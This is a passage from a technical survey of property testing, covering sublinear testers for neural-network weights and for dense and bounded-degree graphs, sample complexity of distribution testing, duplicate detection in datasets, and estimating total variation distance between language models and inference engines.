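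Random inputs fail here only because delta is small. Any network that is (epsilon, delta)-far from the zero function returns 1 on more than a delta fraction of inputs, so at delta = 1%, 110 random inputs are enough for a two-thirds chance of finding such an input. Each run uses the whole network, whereas the weight tester reads only a sample of the weights. But at epsilon = 10%, the formula gives a sample of over 10 million weights, ignoring constant factors.

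Measuring distance in weights also makes some properties meaningless to test. Czumaj and Sohler prove that, unless epsilon is very small, every network of this kind is close to either the zero function or the function that returns 1 on every input except all zeros. On random inputs, the final sum typically varies from its average by about m·√n, while changing an epsilon fraction of the weights can move the average by about epsilon·n·m/2. With 10,000 inputs and delta = 1%, changing about 5% of the weights in each layer is therefore enough. Both functions are monotone, so at that epsilon a monotonicity tester can accept every network without reading anything. The lender could not use such a test to find out whether a better record works against an applicant under its rule.

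These results are far from applying to deployed models. They cover only networks that take bits as inputs and connect every node to every node in the next layer. For any fixed number of layers, the number of queries is independent of the network's size, but with two hidden layers and several outputs it grows as 1/epsilon^33. At epsilon = 10%, that is 10^33 queries before other factors, far more than the number of weights in any existing model. If delta is measured over an unknown distribution of inputs instead of the uniform one, even testing whether a network with one hidden layer computes the zero function takes nearly n queries.

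## Testing dense and sparse graphs

The tester for network weights samples some nodes and reads only the connections between them. The same method can test graphs in general, but only if they have enough connections. A graph consists of n vertices and a set of edges, each joining two vertices. The vertices could be the chemicals in a warehouse, with an edge between any two that react dangerously, or the computers in a network, with an edge for each cable. A graph property cannot depend on how the vertices are named.

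### Two ways to store a graph

The dense model represents an n-vertex graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of vertices. A query checks whether an edge joins two chosen vertices. The graph's distance from a property is the fraction of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs that would have to change for the graph to have the property.

In the bounded-degree model, each vertex has a list of at most d neighbours. A query specifies a vertex and a number i, and returns the vertex's i-th neighbour if it has one. The distance is the fraction of the dn/2 possible edges that would have to change.

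A network of a million computers, each with at most 10 cables, has at most 5 million edges among 500 billion pairs, so in the dense model it is within 0.001% of a graph with no edges. A graph with no edges has no triangles, so at epsilon = 1% a dense-model tester for "no triangles" can accept this network, and every other network this sparse, without making a query. In the bounded-degree model, the same epsilon allows only 50,000 edges to be wrong.

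Some properties are trivial to test in the dense model because every graph is close to having them. For example, adding n − 1 edges is enough to connect any graph, and these make up only a 2/n fraction of the vertex pairs. Testing other properties reduces to estimating how many edges the graph has. A graph is planar if it can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing edges, and a planar graph has at most 3n − 6 edges (for n ≥ 3). A planarity tester can therefore reject if a noticeable share of random pairs are edges and accept otherwise, which takes O(1/epsilon) queries unless epsilon is tiny. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Testing Graph Properties in the Dense Graph Model*, lists both cases under "abuses of the model".

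Many real networks fit neither model, because most of their vertices have only a few neighbours but some have thousands. A third model allows both kinds of query and measures distance relative to the number of edges the graph actually has. Goldreich considers it the most relevant to applications, but it is harder to analyse and there are fewer results for it. Goldreich called for more work on it in *Contemplations on Testing Graph Properties* (2005).

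### Bipartiteness in dense graphs

Suppose the warehouse has two rooms, and no two chemicals in the same room may react. This is possible if the graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices split into two groups with no edge inside either group. The tester works as follows:

1. Pick a set number of vertices at random.
2. Query every pair of them.
3. Accept if the graph formed by these vertices is bipartite, and reject otherwise.

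Any part of a bipartite graph is bipartite, so the tester has one-sided error. When it rejects, it can show a cycle with an odd number of edges, whose vertices cannot be split into two groups with every edge running between the groups.

We begin with a stricter property, which also requires every chemical to react with everything in the other room. A single vertex u then determines the division, because its neighbours must be in the other room and all remaining vertices in its own. If the graph is epsilon-far from the property, more than an epsilon fraction of pairs violate this division. Each round of the test queries the three pairs among u and two random vertices, so it finds a violation with probability of about epsilon or more. At epsilon = 1%, 110 rounds are enough.

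For ordinary bipartiteness, a vertex with no edge to u could go on either side, so the tester needs a larger set U to fix the division. We split the sample into U and a second set S. Once we decide how to divide U, every vertex with a neighbour in U must go on the opposite side from that neighbour. Call a vertex busy if it has at least epsilon·n/6 neighbours. If U is large enough, then with probability at least 3/4, all but at most epsilon·n/6 of the busy vertices have a neighbour in U.

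If the graph is epsilon-far from bipartite, every division of its vertices leaves more than epsilon·n²/2 edges inside the two groups. At most epsilon·n²/6 of these touch a busy vertex with no neighbour in U, and at most epsilon·n²/6 touch a vertex that isn't busy. So at least epsilon·n²/6 of the edges inside the groups join two vertices whose places the division of U determines. A random pair from S is one of these edges with probability at least epsilon/3. S must contain enough pairs to rule out all 2^|U| ways of dividing U at once, where |U| is the number of vertices in U.

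At epsilon = 10%, this calculation gives 327 vertices in U and 6,760 random pairs in S for a two-thirds chance of rejection. The tester queries the pairs between U and S and the pairs chosen in S, about 4.4 million in all. A graph with a million vertices has 500 billion pairs, and the tester makes the same number of queries for a graph with a billion vertices. The tester doesn't have to try every division of U, because a standard search quickly determines whether the sampled graph is bipartite.

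Noga Alon and Michael Krivelevich showed that the tester needs a smaller sample than the one used in the proof. About 1/epsilon vertices are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which means about 1/epsilon² queries. No non-adaptive tester can use substantially fewer. An adaptive tester needs at least about 1/epsilon^(3/2) queries, and Goldreich lists the gap between 1/epsilon^(3/2) and 1/epsilon² as an open problem.

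The warehouse can also use the sample to find an actual division. After choosing a division of U that fits the sampled edges, it can place any other chemical by checking which members of U that chemical reacts with. Ron (2009) notes in *Algorithmic and Analysis Techniques in Property Testing* that testers for many other partition problems also provide an approximate solution this way.

Partition problems include dividing the vertices into k groups without internal edges, and finding a clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. Ron points out that it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph with a clique of 20% of its vertices from one whose largest clique has at most 10%. A tester for "has a clique of 20% of the vertices" makes a number of queries independent of n, but it may accept a graph with no large clique if some set of that size is missing only a few edges, because the graph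 is then not "far" from having the property.

### The canonical tester

Goldreich and Luca Trevisan proved that every tester in the dense model can be converted into a canonical tester, which samples random vertices and queries all pairs among them. Graph properties don't depend on how the vertices are named, so we can shuffle the names before running the original tester. The vertices it queries are then a random sample. If it makes q queries, they involve at most 2q vertices, so querying every pair among 2q random vertices covers every query the original tester could make. This takes fewer than 2q² queries.

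In the dense model, adaptive queries can therefore reduce the number of queries to about its square root at best. *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025) reports one such saving, in testing for a clique that contains a fixed share of the vertices. The best known canonical tester makes about 1/epsilon⁴ queries, while another method makes about 1/epsilon^3.5.

The canonical form also makes it easier to protect private data. In *Private Graph Property Testing*, Fichtenberger, Gentle and colleagues (2026) convert any tester with q queries into one that makes at most 2q² queries and sometimes deliberately reverses its answer. In a graph of a million people, with q = 1,000, changing all of one person's connections changes the probability of either answer by a factor of at most 1.004. Such a tester must have two-sided error. If it never rejected a graph with the property, it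 could never reject a graph that differs from one of those in a single person's connections. Repeating this step for one person after another shows that it would accept every graph.

### Triangles and the removal lemma

Three vertices form a triangle if every two of them are joined by an edge, as with three chemicals that all react with each other. To test whether a dense graph is triangle-free, we can repeatedly pick three random vertices and reject if they form a triangle. The number of rounds needed depends on how many triangles a graph must contain if it is epsilon-far from triangle-free.

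A simple count gives only a weak lower bound on the number of triangles. If we pick triangles that share no edges until no more will fit, deleting all their edges destroys every triangle in the graph, so we must have picked more than epsilon·n²/6 triangles. But a graph has about n³/6 sets of three vertices, so this guarantees only that about an epsilon/n fraction of them are triangles. The tester might therefore need a number of rounds proportional to n.

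The triangle removal lemma, which Imre Ruzsa and Endre Szemerédi proved, removes the dependence on n. For every epsilon there is a positive constant c such that, in every large enough graph that is epsilon-far from triangle-free, at least a fraction c of all sets of three vertices are triangles.

The usual proof relies on Szemerédi's regularity lemma. It states that one can divide the vertices of any large graph into T nearly equal parts, where T is bounded independently of n, so that the edges between almost every pair of parts look random. More precisely, almost every pair is regular, meaning that the density of edges between any sizeable subsets of the two parts is close to the density between the parts themselves.

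Given such a partition, we delete all edges inside parts, between parts that don't form a regular pair, and between pairs of parts whose edge density is below 0.2·epsilon. With suitable settings, each step deletes at most 0.1·epsilon·n² edges. The total is less than the epsilon·n²/2 deletions needed to destroy every triangle, so at least one triangle survives. Its vertices lie in three different parts with many random-looking edges between them. Most vertices in the first part have many neighbours in the other two, and regularity ensures that many edges join those neighbours to each other. The graph therefore contains at least 0.4·(0.1·epsilon/T)³·n³ triangles.

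This number can be extremely small. At epsilon = 10%, the proof uses at least 100 parts. Even if 100 were enough, it would guarantee only about 2.4 triangles per trillion sets of three vertices. The actual limit on T is a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height is a polynomial in 1/epsilon. A tower of five twos is 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits. Timothy Gowers proved that some graphs need a tower-sized number of parts, so a better bound for triangles requires a different proof. Jacob Fox found one that reduces the tower's height to the order of log(1/epsilon). *Compactness of abundance in asymmetric hypergraph removal lemmas* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) still gives this as the best bound.

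Triangle-freeness is testable with a constant number of queries, but the proven bound on that number exceeds the number of pairs of vertices in any graph that could exist. In a 2005 article, Goldreich asked researchers to also pay more attention to the dependence on epsilon. An auditor can still run the tester, and any triangle it finds proves that the graph isn't triangle-free. If 2,995 random sets of three vertices contain no triangle, the auditor can also be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all such sets are triangles. But no known result turns this into a useful limit on the graph's distance from triangle-free.

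### Why no polynomial number of queries is enough

The true number of queries may be far below the tower bound, but it grows faster than any polynomial in 1/epsilon. The proof uses sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced, such as S = {1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14}. We make three layers of numbered vertices. For every x from 1 to 14 and every s in S, we join vertex x in the first layer, x + s in the second and x + 2s in the third into a triangle.

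These triangles share no edges, and the graph has no other triangles. In any triangle, the step from the first layer to the second is some a in S, the step from the second to the third is some b in S, and the step from the first to the third is 2c for some c in S. Then a + b = 2c, so c is halfway between a and b. Since no three distinct numbers in S are evenly spaced, a, b and c must be equal, and the triangle is one of those we made.

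Replacing each vertex with a large group of copies gives a graph of any size with the same proportions. Making this graph triangle-free would require changing about 3.2% of its vertex pairs, but only one in 882 sets of three vertices is a triangle. Felix Behrend constructed much larger sets with no three evenly spaced numbers. Graphs built from these sets require at least (1/epsilon)^(c·log(1/epsilon)) queries for some constant c. Goldreich reports that even testers with two-sided error need more queries than any polynomial in 1/epsilon.

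### Which properties take a constant number of queries

The canonical tester suggests which properties can be tested with a number of queries that does not depend on n. A random sample of vertices from a graph looks much like a sample from a random graph with the same regular partition and the same densities between parts. A canonical tester with a fixed sample size can therefore hardly distinguish two graphs that share these densities. Conversely, a large enough sample is enough to determine the graph's partition approximately.

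Alon, Eldar Fischer, Ilan Newman and Asaf Shapira turned this into an exact characterization. A property is testable with a number of queries that depends only on epsilon if and only if testing it reduces to checking whether the graph has one of a finite list of regular partitions. The property of being a copy of one particular random graph fails this condition, because another random graph of the same density has the same kind of partition, but turning it into a copy of the first would require changing a large share of the vertex pairs.

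Alon and Shapira proved that the condition holds for every hereditary property, meaning one that a graph still has after any of its vertices are deleted. Bipartiteness and triangle-freeness are examples. The tester samples vertices and checks whether the subgraph on those vertices has the property. The general proof gives bounds on the sample size that are at least tower-type.

Gishboliner and Shapira survey which properties can be tested with a number of queries polynomial in 1/epsilon. In the table, an induced copy of a graph H is a set of vertices whose edges and non-edges match those of H.

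| Property of a dense graph | Growth in 1/epsilon |
|---|---|
| has a division into k groups with given limits on their sizes and the edges within and between them | polynomial |
| contains no copy of H, where H is bipartite | polynomial |
| contains no copy of H, where H is not bipartite | faster than any polynomial |
| contains no induced path of four vertices | polynomial |
| contains no induced cycle of four vertices | unknown, at most exponential in a polynomial |
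| contains no induced cycle of four or more vertices | polynomial |
| edges mark which pairs are comparable in some partial ranking | faster than any polynomial |

The second row is easy because a graph with many edges always contains many copies of any fixed bipartite graph H. A graph far from having no copies of H must have many edges, so a random sample soon contains a copy. This argument fails for triangles, because a bipartite graph can have half of all possible edges and no triangle.

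A polynomial bound can still be impractical if its degree is high, as with the tester for one-layer neural networks. Colourability has a good bound, because Eric Blais and Cameron Seth proved that a sample of k/epsilon vertices, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to test whether the vertices can be split into k groups with no edges inside any group.

### Searching for small components in a sparse graph

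Random samples of vertices are much less useful in sparse graphs. In the network of a million computers with at most 10 cables each, the chance that any cable joins two of 100 randomly chosen computers is at most about 5%. There is no canonical tester for such graphs. A tester has to start at a vertex and follow edges, which requires adaptive queries because it doesn't know a neighbour's name until it has read the vertex's list of neighbours. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Testing Graph Properties in the Bounded-Degree Graph Model*, proves that non-adaptive testers need at least on the order of √n queries for any property that depends on more than how many neighbours each vertex has.

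We can test whether the network is connected by following edges. If it isn't, it consists of several components with no path between them. Adding m − 1 edges connects m components. Some components may have no room for new edges, but removing one edge from each of these makes room without splitting it. Connecting the network therefore takes at most 2m − 1 changes.

A graph that is epsilon-far from connected needs more than epsilon·dn/2 changes, so it has more than epsilon·dn/4 components. At most half that many can have more than 8/(epsilon·d) vertices, because larger components would use up all n vertices. More than epsilon·dn/8 components are therefore small, and since each contains at least one vertex, a random vertex lies in a small component with probability above epsilon·d/8. The tester works as follows:

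1. Pick a random vertex.
2. Explore its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, until nothing new is left or the search has found more than 8/(epsilon·d) vertices.
3. Reject if the search ran out of vertices before it had reached the whole graph.
4. Otherwise start again, and accept after a set number of searches.

In the computer network, with epsilon = 1%, a small component has at most 80 computers, and at least 1.25% of computers are in small components. For 95% confidence, the tester needs 239 searches of at most 800 queries each, or at most about 191,000 queries in total. Reading the whole network would take up to 10 million queries.

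This calculation assumes both that few computers lie in small components and that every search is long, which can't happen together. If the small components are single computers, there may be few of them to hit, but each search can stop almost immediately. If they all have 80 computers, the searches are long, but the 12,500 or more small components contain all million computers. Running many short searches and a few long ones covers every case with about 1/epsilon queries, up to logarithmic factors.

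Triangle-freeness is also easy to test in this model. Deleting every edge at every vertex that lies in a triangle removes all triangles, and it deletes at most d edges for each of these vertices. So in a graph that is epsilon-far from triangle-free, more than epsilon·n/2 vertices lie in triangles. This argument doesn't need a regularity lemma. At epsilon = 1%, checking the surroundings of 220 random vertices gives a two-thirds chance of finding a triangle. With 10 neighbours per vertex, this takes at most about 24,000 queries. The guarantee differs from the one in the dense model, where this network counts as almost triangle-free whatever it contains.

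### Random walks and odd cycles

Bipartiteness becomes harder in the bounded-degree model. A sparse graph can be far from bipartite even though all its odd cycles are long, so looking around individual vertices finds nothing wrong. Goldreich describes a tester that uses random walks, which move to a random neighbour at each step:

1. Pick a random starting vertex.
2. Take about √n random walks from it, each with a number of steps that is a polynomial in log n and 1/epsilon.
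3. Reject if the walks reach some vertex after both an even and an odd number of steps.
4. Otherwise start again, and accept after about 1/epsilon starting vertices.

The tester rejects only if it finds two routes to the same vertex, one of even length and one of odd length. Together they contain an odd cycle, which a bipartite graph cannot have, so the tester never rejects a bipartite graph. The number of walks is based on the birthday paradox. If the walks end at nearly random vertices among n, two are likely to end at the same vertex after about √n walks.

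The proof is simplest for graphs in which a walk reaches every vertex with roughly equal probability. For each vertex, it compares the probability of arriving after an even number of steps with that of arriving after an odd number. If one probability is much larger than the other at nearly all vertices, we can divide the vertices by which is larger, and few edges will lie inside either group. The graph is then close to bipartite. Otherwise, an even walk and an odd walk are likely to meet, and 25·√(n/epsilon) walks from one starting vertex are enough for a two-thirds chance of rejection. The general proof divides the graph into regions where walks spread evenly, and the number of walks grows by factors polynomial in log n and 1/epsilon.

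For a graph with a million vertices and epsilon = 10%, the simple case takes about 79,000 walks. If each walk has 100 steps, the tester takes 7.9 million steps in total, while the whole graph has at most 10 million list entries. The method only becomes worthwhile for much larger graphs. With a billion vertices and walks of the same length, it would take 250 million steps, compared with 10 billion entries.

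The dependence on √n is unavoidable. One can build a graph from a single cycle through all n vertices, with n even, by adding edges that give each vertex one more neighbour. If every added edge joins vertices an odd number of steps apart along the cycle, the graph is bipartite. If the added edges are random, the graph is almost always more than 1% away from bipartite. A tester with q queries has at most about a q²/n chance of returning to a vertex it has already seen, and until it does, the answers it receives look equally random for both kinds of graph. For three groups instead of two, the number of queries needed is proportional to n.

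On the same graphs, a tester with one-sided error can need more queries than one with two-sided error. A graph with m components has no cycles exactly when it has n − m edges, so a two-sided tester can estimate both numbers and compare them, using a number of queries polynomial in 1/epsilon. A one-sided tester must find a cycle before it can reject, which takes at least on the order of √n queries. Goldreich shows how to come close to this using the bipartiteness tester. We insert an extra vertex into each edge with probability 1/2, so each cycle ends up with odd length with probability 1/2, while a graph with no cycles stays bipartite.

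### Planar graphs and others that split into small parts

Some sparse graphs are easier to test because deleting a small fraction of their edges breaks them into small pieces. For example, deleting 1% of the edges in a square grid can leave blocks of 100 by 100 vertices, however large the grid is. A family of graphs is hyperfinite if, for any epsilon greater than 0, deleting at most an epsilon fraction of the possible edges can break each graph into pieces whose maximum size doesn't depend on n. Planar graphs with at most d neighbours per vertex are hyperfinite.

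A planarity tester can use this through a partition oracle, a procedure that finds the piece containing a given vertex by exploring only the vertex's surroundings. Its answers must all fit a single division of the whole graph. The tester first samples random edges to estimate how many run between pieces, and rejects if there are too many. It then picks random vertices and rejects if any of their pieces isn't planar. A graph that is far from planar must fail at least one of these checks often, because otherwise deleting the few edges between pieces and the edges inside the few nonplanar pieces would make it planar.

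The first check is essential. A random graph with three neighbours per vertex is far from planar, but the surroundings of most vertices contain no cycles and are therefore planar. The graph fails the first check because cutting it into small pieces requires deleting many edges.

Goldreich reviews a tester that works for every minor-closed property, meaning one that a graph keeps when we delete vertices or edges or merge the two ends of an edge. The number of steps it takes is quasi-polynomial in 1/epsilon, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

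If the checker knows that a graph belongs to a hyperfinite family, it can test every property with a number of queries that doesn't depend on n. For a planar road network, even testing bipartiteness or three-colourability takes no more queries as the network grows. The pieces of a hyperfinite graph have limited size, so there are only finitely many kinds, and their frequencies determine the graph up to a small fraction of its edges. The checker can estimate these frequencies well enough by exploring around random vertices. Fichtenberger and colleagues prove that this remains possible with privacy protection.

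The next table compares the two models for general graphs. It omits constant factors, logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. Entries that contain n are for a fixed epsilon.

| Property | Queries in the dense model | Queries in the bounded-degree model |
|---|---|---|
| connected | none if epsilon is at least 2/n | 1/epsilon |
| bipartite | 1/epsilon² | √n |
| three-colourable | 1/epsilon² | n |
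| triangle-free | more than any polynomial in 1/epsilon, at most a tower of height about log(1/epsilon) | 1/epsilon |
| no cycles | 1/epsilon | polynomial in 1/epsilon, or √n with one-sided error |
| planar | 1/epsilon | at most quasi-polynomial in 1/epsilon |
| same number of neighbours at every vertex | 1/epsilon² | 1/epsilon |

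## Testing datasets and generative models as distributions

An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, or draw a thousand random records from a dataset, but usually can't look up the probability of a particular answer or record. The object being tested is a probability distribution p, which gives a probability p(i) to each of N possible values, and the tester sees only samples from it.

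Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions p and q are. It is half the sum of |p(i) − q(i)| over all values i, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. For example, if two chatbots are at distance 0.1, the frequencies with which they give any type of answer differ by at most 10 percentage points. The basic task is identity testing. Given a reference distribution q and samples from an unknown p, the tester must accept if p equals q and reject if p is epsilon-far from q, each with probability at least 2/3.

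### Counting collisions

The simplest reference is the uniform distribution, which gives every value probability 1/N. The collision tester works as follows:

1. Draw m samples.
2. Count the collisions, which are pairs of samples with the same value.
3. Reject if the count exceeds a threshold, and accept otherwise.

Any departure from uniformity makes collisions more likely. Two samples both have value i with probability p(i)², so the probability that they collide is the sum of all p(i)². If we write p(i) as 1/N + a(i), the a(i) add up to 0, so the collision probability is 1/N plus the sum of their squares. If p is epsilon-far from uniform, the absolute values of the a(i) add up to more than 2·epsilon. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the a(i) have the same absolute value, and even then it exceeds 4·epsilon²/N. The collision probability is therefore 1/N for the uniform distribution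 and more than (1 + 4·epsilon²)/N for any distribution that is epsilon-far from it.

Suppose a distribution covers a million values, half of them 20% more likely than average and the other half 20% less likely. Its distance from uniform is 0.1. A set of 100,000 samples contains about 5 billion pairs, so we expect 5,000 collisions from the uniform distribution and 5,200 from the uneven one. The standard deviation is about 70 in both cases. With a threshold of 5,100 collisions, the tester is wrong about 8% of the time on each distribution.

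The tester needs few samples because of the birthday paradox, which also set the number of random walks in the bipartiteness tester. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With a million equally likely values, the first collision typically appears after about 1,200 samples.

The birthday paradox also limits every other tester. Compare the uniform distribution on a million values with the uniform distribution on a randomly chosen half of them. The two are at distance 1/2. A sample of 300 contains a collision about 4% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. Without a collision, the tester sees 300 different random values in both cases and can't tell them apart. It therefore needs on the order of √N samples even when epsilon is large.

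Goldreich and Ron proposed the collision tester while studying random walks on graphs, and showed that about √N/epsilon⁴ samples are enough. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) improves this bound to √N/epsilon². Liam Paninski had already proved that no tester can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a million values and epsilon = 0.1, √N/epsilon² is 100,000 samples, whereas learning the whole distribution to the same accuracy takes on the order of N/epsilon², or 100 million. These figures leave out constant factors, which matter in practice. The formula proved in the 2016 paper for an error probability of 1/4 gives 80 million samples here, because it covers every possible distribution and uses generous bounds. An auditor can get a better estimate of how many samples to draw by simulating the kinds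 of unevenness they expect.

### Other references and two unknown distributions

Testing against any other known distribution reduces to testing uniformity, as Goldreich showed. Suppose the reference distribution assigns probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three values. Whenever the first value appears in the sample, we replace it with one of two new values, chosen by a coin toss. If the unknown distribution matches the reference, the result is uniform over four values. Otherwise, the result is as far from uniform as the unknown distribution is from the reference. Most reference distributions need their probabilities rounded first, but this increases the number of samples by only a constant factor.

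Sometimes there is no known reference, only samples from each of two distributions, such as last year's customer questions and this year's. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) proves that testing whether the two distributions are equal takes on the order of N^(2/3)/epsilon^(4/3) or √N/epsilon² samples, whichever is larger. Without a known reference, the tester has to use the samples to identify which values are common before it can give their frequent collisions less weight.

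A typical test counts how often each value appears in the two samples. If the counts are X and Y, it adds up

((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

over all values that appear, and rejects if the total is large. When the distributions are equal, chance alone makes (X − Y)² about as large as X + Y on average, so the terms roughly cancel.

Reducing the error probability delta of a distribution test can take fewer samples than running the test repeatedly and taking a majority vote. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) proves a bound whose main terms grow by 26% and 41% when delta falls from 1% to 0.01%, whereas majority voting would need twice as many repetitions.

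All these testers guarantee acceptance only when the distributions are exactly equal. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that exact equality is often unrealistic, since references are imprecise and real data contain errors. An auditor may prefer to estimate the distance between the distributions, but this takes far more samples, on the order of N/(epsilon²·log N). The table compares these tasks, leaving out constant factors.

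| Task | Order of samples | N = 1 million, epsilon = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| test against a known distribution | √N/epsilon² | 100,000 |
| test whether two unknown distributions are equal | larger of N^(2/3)/epsilon^(4/3) and √N/epsilon² | 215,000 |
| estimate the distance to within epsilon | N/(epsilon²·log N) | 7.2 million |
| learn the distribution to within epsilon | N/epsilon² | 100 million |

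### Duplicates and coverage in a dataset

Collisions can also reveal duplicates. Suppose a seller claims that the 100 million documents in a dataset are all different, but every document actually appears twice. Reading documents one at a time would not reveal this, because each looks normal by itself. But a random sample of 25,000 documents contains about three matching pairs on average, and has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Sorting the sample puts identical documents next to each other, which avoids comparing all 312 million pairs.

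How many records the auditor needs depends on how the duplicates are spread. If 1% of the records have a copy elsewhere, the auditor needs 250,000 records for a 96% chance of finding a pair. If the same 1% consists of a million copies of one document, 500 records are enough. An exact comparison misses copies with small edits, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as the same document.

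Coverage is harder to measure. Suppose a company generates customer questions that should cover a million product codes. If the questions are spread evenly over all the codes, a sample of 100,000 questions contains about 95,200 different codes. If they are spread evenly over only half, it contains about 90,600. The auditor can easily distinguish these two cases, but real questions are rarely spread evenly, and a code missing from the sample may be rare or absent.

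In 2011, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved that estimating the number of different values takes on the order of N/log N samples when the values aren't assumed to be evenly spread. This requires every value that occurs to have probability at least 1/N, since otherwise any number of values could be too rare to see. They proved the same bound for estimating entropy. For a million codes, N/log N is about 72,000, while √N, the corresponding figure for testing uniformity at a fixed epsilon, is 1,000. Doubling the number of possible codes nearly doubles the sample needed to measure coverage.

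An estimator's information about the distribution comes mainly from how many values appear once, twice, three times and so on in the sample. Estimation is difficult because two distributions can produce nearly the same counts even when one has many more values than the other.

### Why samples are not enough for text

A sequence of n bits can take 2^n values, so identity testing takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, which is about a million for 40 bits and a quadrillion for 100. Text can require far more. If a language model chooses among 20 equally likely tokens at each step, it can produce 20^100 different texts of 100 tokens, and the square root of that number has 66 digits. A million sampled texts would almost certainly all be different, whichever model produced them.

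One way around this is to assume that the distribution has a simple structure. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) approximate a language model with a weighted automaton, a machine with a limited number of states whose transitions carry numerical weights. They then test from samples alone whether a distribution over strings matches such a machine. Most language models are transformers, but the reduction to an automaton covers only transformers with one layer. It also builds a table with an entry for every pair of strings up to a chosen length. With the Qwen models' vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, even a maximum length of one token gives 23 billion entries.

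### Testing a model one token at a time

Language models can allow more than sampling whole texts. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. An auditor may be able to choose the beginning of a text, called a prefix, and sample the next token. Some services also return the next-token probabilities, and multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text, given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole text.

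Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, work out how many queries it takes to estimate the distance between two models with this kind of access. A query is one request about the next token after a chosen prefix. Let n be the length of the texts in tokens, K the largest number of tokens that can come next at any step, and σ the relative error in the probabilities the service returns. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and its last column assumes n = 500, K = 20 and epsilon = 0.1.

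| What a query returns | Order of queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| one sampled token | n²K/epsilon² | 500 million |
| probabilities with error σ | (n + n²σ²)/epsilon² | 300,000 at σ = 10% |
| exact probabilities | n/epsilon² | 50,000 |

None of these numbers grows exponentially with the length of the text. The bound for exact probabilities is optimal up to a constant factor. For sampled tokens, the best known lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by about a factor of n, so a much faster method may exist.

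With exact probabilities, the estimator for two models A and B is simple:

1. Generate a text x from A.
2. Calculate its probabilities A(x) and B(x) under the two models.
3. Record 1 − B(x)/A(x) if B(x) is smaller than A(x), and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat with new texts and take the average.

For example, suppose A and B answer only "yes" or "no", and A answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6. When A produces "yes", we record 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25, and when it produces "no", we record 0. The average is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is the distance between A and B. In general, each text x with A(x) > B(x) contributes A(x)·(1 − B(x)/A(x)) = A(x) − B(x) to the average, and these differences add up to the total variation distance.

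Each recorded number lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. It shows that 185 texts are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of text length or vocabulary size. Generating a 500-token text and scoring it under both models takes 1,500 queries, so 185 such texts take about 280,000.

A service may return slightly different probabilities for the same prefix each time, because they depend on which other requests the hardware is processing. These errors make two identical models appear to differ. The auditor can repeat each query and average the results, but getting an accurate average for every text takes many queries. Price and colleagues instead make rough measurements on many texts and use a smaller set of texts to estimate how much the result would change with more accurate measurements. Measuring the same text both ways keeps the random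 variation in these corrections small. On one set of real measurements, this method used up to about a quarter fewer queries than repeating every query the best fixed number of times.

The same method can treat a sampled token as an extremely noisy measurement, one that gives the chosen token probability 1 and every other token 0, which is why sampling needs so many more queries. In a constructed example where the true distance was known, reaching an average error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities. On real models, a simple estimator that used only samples was still far below the true distance after 250,000 samples per text, because it couldn't measure the probabilities of rare tokens.

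### The same weights on two engines

Price and colleagues used their method to compare two inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, which are programs for running language models. Both ran a small Qwen model with identical weights and chose each token from the 20 most likely. They estimated a distance of 0.586 from 512 texts per engine, each 500 tokens long and continuing the same prompt. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling error is at most about 0.04 with 95% confidence. At that distance, the best possible method could tell which engine produced a single text 79% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

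When both engines allowed a token, the probabilities they gave it typically differed by only about 5%, but such differences accumulate over 500 tokens. About half the distance came from texts containing a token that one engine could never have produced because it ranked the token just outside its top 20. These texts make the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between language models, infinite, but they add to the total variation distance only in proportion to how often they occur.

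The result also depended heavily on the settings:

| Change to the measurement | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| none | 0.586 |
| choose from the top 5 tokens | 0.86 |
| choose from the top 100 tokens | 0.45 |
| ask for code instead of a story | 0.37 |
| score the same texts in batches of 256 instead of 512 | 0.363 |
| use the engines' built-in scoring function | 0.550 |

The batch-size row uses texts from the original run, so it shows how sensitive the scoring is, not the true distance between engines at that batch size. The built-in function fails in a more basic way, because it calculates probabilities differently from the code that generates text. The function gave probability zero to 37% of the texts that SGLang itself produced. To get accurate probabilities, Price and colleagues made each engine generate the given text again token by token, overriding its choices.

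A distance of 0.586 between engines means that an auditor may find a large difference between long texts from an honest provider and texts from the same model on another machine. The texts can still be equally good, since the distance measures differences in wording, not quality. A fair comparison has to match the provider's engine and settings, which customers often don't know.

### Did this model write these programs?

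Access to probabilities also helps when the samples come from an unknown source. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents Anubis, a tool that tests whether a suspect model wrote most of a given collection of programs. Anubis generates an equally large collection from the suspect model and calculates the model's probability of producing each program in either collection. It then sorts the programs into buckets so that probabilities within a bucket differ by at most a factor of two.

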